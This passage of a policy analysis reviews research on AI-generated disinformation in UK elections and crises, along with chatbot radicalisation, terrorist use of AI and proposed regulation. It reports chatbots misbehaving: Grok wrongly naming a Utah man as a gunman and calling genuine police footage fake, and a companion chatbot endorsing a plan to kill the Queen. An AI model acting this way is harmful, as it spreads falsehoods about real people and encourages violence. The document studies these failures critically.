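Under its last heading, empowering society, the report called for compulsory lessons in digital literacy and critical thinking in primary and secondary schools. The authors admitted that very few people had used the existing voluntary resources, which supports making lessons compulsory but doesn't show that they work. They also wanted a review of gaps in the powers of Ofcom and the Electoral Commission, and a legal duty on platforms to give trusted researchers data on harmful disinformation campaigns. The data duty is probably the most valuable proposal, because without it nobody can properly test whether fakes affect votes or whether the other remedies work.

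### Free speech, labels and removal

If AI fakes haven't changed an election result, it is fair to ask why the state should restrict political speech because of them. A broad ban on deepfakes of politicians would put satirists at particular risk, because it would cover the Lammy video as well as the Connolly one.

According to Gilbert + Tobin, CETaS was cautious about how broad prohibitions such as those in Singapore, South Korea and Brazil affect free speech, and recommended that Britain at least require provenance records in altered political adverts. A label leaves the material online and lets voters judge it. Labelling also fits the evidence better than removal, because the best-documented harm to voters in general is that they can't tell whether what they see is genuine.

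The report's proposal to widen section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 is much harder to defend. The section makes it an offence to publish certain false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, and CETaS wanted it to cover disinformation more broadly, including about a party's policies. But parties argue about the meaning of one another's policies all the time, and a court would have to decide when a hostile reading of a manifesto became a crime. Full Fact proposes a narrower change, making clear that the existing offences apply to synthetic audio and video while taking care to protect satire and parody. That would deal with deepfakes without bringing ordinary political argument into the courts.

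### What Parliament and the regulators have done

Ministers have gone furthest on sexual deepfakes. After users of X's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images, the government moved in January 2026 to make creating or sharing such material without consent a "priority offence", according to Full Fact's *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026). Ofcom was already investigating X.

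Other political deepfakes remain largely outside the criminal law. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. He reported it to the police, who told him it didn't meet the test for a crime. He could in theory sue for defamation, but that is expensive and the people behind such videos are often anonymous.

The main opportunity to change this has been the Representation of the People Bill, which the government published in February 2026. Full Fact (2026) acknowledged that the Bill would extend the imprint rules and strengthen the Electoral Commission's enforcement powers, both of which CETaS had also raised. But when MPs first debated it, the Bill did not require parties to label AI-altered content or settle whether section 106 covers deepfakes. The Electoral Commission and a Speaker's Conference on the safety of MPs had also asked for section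 106 to be updated. Stockwell was therefore not alone in pressing for reform, and the overlap between the Bill and CETaS's work is not evidence that he influenced it.

The Bill passed the Commons in September. On 30 November several peers called for a ban on AI fakes of politicians. The government refused, saying there is no "reliable" way to tell whether AI made a piece of content (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*).

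That is a good argument against automatic removal but a weaker one against having any rule at all, because Freeman knew without a detector that he hadn't defected. But if the law took a politician's word, a dishonest one could have an embarrassing genuine recording taken down by calling it a deepfake. Provenance rules avoid that problem by requiring campaigners to declare their own edits, although an anonymous faker won't comply.

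Stockwell described a gap between the regulators in January 2025, and it remains. The Labour MP Emily Darlington told PoliticsHome that the Electoral Commission has no real remit online, while the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, doesn't cover elections. The Commission has asked for legally enforceable takedown powers, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory. It is also developing its pilot into a service that would alert candidates within three hours of a significant deepfake appearing and leave them to respond. Rangarajan doubts that his organisation is the right one to monitor social media on a large scale and would like another public body to do it.

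Researchers' access to platform data has advanced a little further. The Data (Use and Access) Act offers a way to provide it, but in 2026 Full Fact was still urging ministers to set up a working scheme. Full Fact's *Crisis response protocols* also asks Parliament to add to the Bill a statutory protocol for informing the public about serious election disinformation, much like the one CETaS proposed. Kambo (2026) reports in *Loose ends* that the Electoral Commission was also calling for a stronger Bill in late November, while the Lords were still examining it.

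## AI, extremism and public crises

Unlike elections, terrorist attacks and riots come with little warning, and in the first hours people want more information than anyone can reliably give them. Stockwell examined what AI adds to the confusion in *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, which he wrote with Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald. CETaS published it in February 2026, and a grant programme at the UK AI Security Institute supported the work.

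The authors use "AI information threat" to mean AI tools creating, spreading or repeating false or inflammatory content. The term covers more than the viral fakes Stockwell counted in 2024. It also includes a hateful song that makes no factual claim and a chatbot error that nobody intended.

### Fifteen crises

According to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026), the team reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and ran a simulated security incident. They identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI information threats played a role.

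The review can establish that a fake existed and roughly how many people saw it, if the original investigators were right. Interviews are better for finding out where government procedures fail or what companies see but don't publish. They don't reliably show how common a threat is, because people who work on a threat tend to think it serious. A simulation can expose gaps in a plan, such as nobody knowing whom to call at an AI company. But it can't show how the public would react to fakes outside the exercise, because whoever writes the scenario decides how the fakes spread.

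Without a count of the crises in which AI played no part, we can't use the figure of 15 to work out how often AI is involved. So many people now use AI tools that a major crisis with no AI content at all would be surprising. A similar count for 2026 could easily be higher even if AI had not become any more harmful.

### Making, spreading and repeating falsehoods

*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) divides the problem into three stages. People use AI to make content, AI-run websites and bots spread it, and chatbots repeat it to users who ask what is going on.

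His main example of the first stage is from Australia, where two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in December 2025. A deepfake image then appeared to show a survivor faking his injuries. The Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin disinformation operation, shared the image, which drew more than 10 million views on social media. The image supported an antisemitic conspiracy theory that Israeli intelligence had staged the attack. It clearly harmed the survivor, but it is not known how many people believed it.

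Governments make this material too. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Iran's supreme leader posted an AI-generated image of missile strikes that received over 6 million views. Israel's foreign minister posted an AI-generated video of the bombing of Evin prison that made the strike look far more precise than it was. Stockwell describes both posts in *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), his evidence to the panel that reviews Meta's content decisions. He found that most AI content in that war exaggerated one side's military strength.

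Other people mislead the public without meaning to. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, amateur detectives used AI tools to sharpen blurry FBI pictures of the suspect. The tools added details that weren't in the originals and sometimes changed the shape of his face, which could have led people to accuse the wrong man.

At the second stage, some websites use AI to rewrite trending topics as polished news stories, which bot networks like those Stockwell had found in elections can spread to a large audience. One of these websites, Channel3Now, published a false name for the suspect in the 2024 Southport murders. Stockwell also cites the 2025 car ramming at Liverpool FC's victory parade, after which inauthentic accounts produced 40 per cent of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker. These accounts were apparently run to earn money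 from engagement, but their posts were not necessarily written with generative AI.

The third stage depends on how chatbots find information. They can answer questions about past events from their training data, but they have to search the web for an attack that began an hour ago. They may find little except rumour, and they often repeat what they find instead of declining to answer. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, X's chatbot Grok misidentified old footage of a Sudanese airport as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. After the Kirk shooting, it said that a registered Democrat from Utah had been identified as the gunman, and wrongly attributed this to major news outlets.

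The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reports that Grok also said a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a protest was fake, a claim that drew two million views. Grok's errors and the sharpened photographs are the clearest cases in Stockwell's work of AI adding a new falsehood, although Grok may have picked up the accusation against the Utah voter from an existing rumour.

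### What AI contributed at Southport

In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. False rumours spread that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the lack of facts about the suspect "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". Extremist groups used the rumours to organise anti-Muslim protests. During the days of rioting that followed, people attacked migrant communities and injured police officers.

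Channel3Now's role is less certain than the coverage implies. The CETaS team found that its owners had set it up through a service that "markets itself as using AI to generate content for users seeking passive income", and that someone had used AI to repackage articles so that they looked more credible. The team concluded that AI-generated misinformation had "played a role" in the falsehoods after the murders. But the service's advertising doesn't show how a particular article was written. Even if a chatbot wrote every sentence, the false name could have come from a person's post that the software reworked. The headline of Regent (2026), *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, does not allow for that possibility.

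AI played a clearer role in some of the inflammatory material. Within 24 hours, songs and cartoons that showed signs of being AI-generated were circulating, and some encouraged violence against Muslims. Stockwell cites an analysis in which violent, xenophobic AI material was three times more likely to be viewed during the riots than content not made with AI.

There may not have been much AI content during the riots, however. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, cites a study of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. Only about 2 per cent of the posts featured AI content. If the same share applied during the riots and each AI post drew three times as many views as an ordinary one, AI posts would have received about 6 per cent of the views. The two figures come from different periods, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests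 that people saw far more hostile material that didn't involve AI.

The rest of what happened can be explained without generative AI. According to researchers cited by Poland Insight, platforms' recommendation algorithms and posts by influential political figures helped to spread the rumour about the suspect, and extremist groups did the organising.

To show that AI caused some of the violence, a researcher would need evidence that the riots would have been smaller without it. Knowing what convicted rioters had seen before they set out would help. The researcher could also compare disorder in towns where AI content circulated widely with disorder in similar towns where it didn't. That comparison could mislead, because people in towns with more existing hostility would probably both share more of the content and riot more.

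Stockwell's published examples concern what people posted and viewed. They show that AI content accompanied the violence and that some of its makers wanted to incite more. The content probably contributed to the violence, but nobody has shown how much. Horton's statement that AI content "encouraged real-world violence" is a fair description of the material's message, but it isn't evidence that anyone acted on it.

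### Can chatbots radicalise people?

At Southport, extremists exploited an event that had already happened. Stockwell and his co-authors left it to future research to examine how terrorists might use chatbots to plan attacks, so most of the evidence on that, and on whether chatbots can draw people into extremism, comes from others.

Jonathan Hall, a barrister, was the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation until November 2026. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) considers seven ways generative AI might aid terrorism and calls chatbot radicalisation the most difficult. A chatbot is always available, doesn't get impatient and tends to agree with its user, so a lonely person who is already looking for extreme answers could talk to one for weeks without hearing any disagreement.

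Hall's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. When he told his companion chatbot, Sarai, that this was his purpose, it replied, "That's very wise". Hall knew of no other case in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack plan. Even in this case, the chatbot's influence is unclear. It encouraged Chail, but he had poor mental health and raised the plan himself in the exchange Hall quotes, and he might have kept to it without the chatbot.

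Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, found that Hall's statement was already out of date. He lists several attacks and plots whose planners had consulted AI, including the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and a stabbing at a Finnish school. But Chail's was still the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping to radicalise someone towards political violence. A chatbot that radicalises someone helps to bring about the decision to commit violence, whereas one that gives information to a person already set on it serves much the same purpose as a search engine or a manual.

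The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, has since tested chatbots for this risk. Its *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) assessed general-purpose and companion chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate. Some reinforced the user's worldview, while others disengaged or gave a generic refusal. Developers can evidently build chatbots that don't reinforce such views, but the test doesn't measure how these conversations affect real people's beliefs.

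### Why terrorists were slow to adopt AI

In September 2025, Wells judged that terrorist groups' use of generative AI was mostly experimental, despite their reputation for taking up new technology early. For example, a branch of Islamic State used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in 2024, but this did not become a regular practice.

Wells compares terrorists with organised criminals, who quickly adopted AI for fraud and other crimes. Lack of skill or money can't account for much of terrorists' slower adoption, since many of the tools are free and easy to use. Nor can content moderation, which fails to keep ordinary terrorist propaganda offline. Age and hierarchy don't seem to explain much either, since some old, hierarchical criminal organisations have adopted AI too. Wells suggests that ideology may be part of the answer and that many groups may be satisfied with their existing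 methods. Hall says that al-Qaeda values authentic messages from its leaders and might lose credibility if followers suspected that a machine had written them.

More recent evidence suggests that extremists' use of AI is growing. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also cites interviews in which Boko Haram militants said they used chatbots "a lot" to improve their operations.

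These findings make it hard to keep describing adoption as slow, at least for planning attacks. They provide less evidence on whether AI has made terrorists more dangerous. Wells predicted that AI would appear in more investigations simply because more people were using it for everything, and none of the cases he examined involved a capability that would have been hard to get elsewhere.

Hall proposes a new offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred. The offence would cover a purpose-built extremist chatbot, but probably not Sarai, which ran on Replika, a commercial companion app.

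### DebunkBot and other protective uses

Stockwell also argues that chatbots can draw people away from false beliefs. His main example is DebunkBot, which reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent in the 2024 Science experiment. Every participant had said they believed at least one such theory, and the chatbot tailored its rebuttals to each person. If the 20 per cent is a relative fall, someone who was 80 per cent confident in a theory would end up at about 64 per cent, still leaning towards belief. Some of the reductions lasted up to two months.

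This result is impressive, but it doesn't transfer easily to a riot. DebunkBot can argue from evidence that people have gathered about well-known theories, but there may be no such evidence in the hours after an attack. The same problem leads Grok into error. The participants had also agreed to take part, whereas a committed extremist has little reason to open a debunking app. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, notes that it remains difficult to reach people who rarely come into contact with prevention work offline.

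Other tools help the authorities respond to false claims. After the Southport riots, a system called the Social Media Analytics and Reporting Tool showed how quickly false claims had spread and where in the UK they were concentrated. Stockwell says this information could help officials aim accurate messages at the places most at risk. In Taiwan, users of the messaging app LINE can send a link to a chatbot that compares it with existing fact-checks. If the chatbot finds no match, users can forward the link to a human checker. The service handled more than 230,000 submissions during the Covid-19 pandemic.

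### Preparing for the next crisis

*Adding Fuel to the Fire* recommends that the government write a crisis plan specifically for AI. Officials would monitor agreed indicators, use severity thresholds to decide when to escalate, and have a formal process for sharing data with AI companies. The thresholds would be hard to set. A threshold based on views would catch the Bondi Beach image, but a post seen by a few hundred people might be more dangerous if they all lived near its target. The EU already has stronger powers. Under its Digital Services Act, it can require large platforms to adapt their recommendation systems and promote official information in an emergency, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025).

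The report also recommends that AI companies show a pop-up warning that a chatbot's answers are unreliable while an incident is unfolding. This would be cheap, and the fault it addresses is well documented. However, a pop-up shown to the person asking won't help others who see the answer after it has spread, as Grok's claim about the police video did. A rule that chatbots should not name suspects before the police do would have been more useful after the Kirk shooting.

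The team wanted Ofcom to examine the profit motive in its consultation on fraudulent advertising, planned for summer 2026. They cite research that found 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages. McDonald says the people behind many content farms are "driven primarily by greed rather than grievance", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*. This recommendation fits the evidence from Southport and Liverpool best. Cutting off advertising money could make sites like Channel3Now unprofitable, though it wouldn't stop the Pravda network or people who make hateful songs out of conviction.

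None of these measures would fill the information vacuum that the parliamentary inquiry described. To fill it, the police would have to release facts about a suspect sooner, where the law on fair trials allows.

Data sharing has made some progress. The report recommended that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, open new channels for exchanging intelligence on threats. In October 2026, *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) still called for channels linking AI companies and social media platforms, although an industry counter-terrorism body had started one for its own members that year. The paper recommends CETaS's AI Disinformation Incident Repository as a model for collecting evidence from outside researchers. In May 2024, Stockwell and his colleagues had asked the government to keep a similar repository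 for elections.
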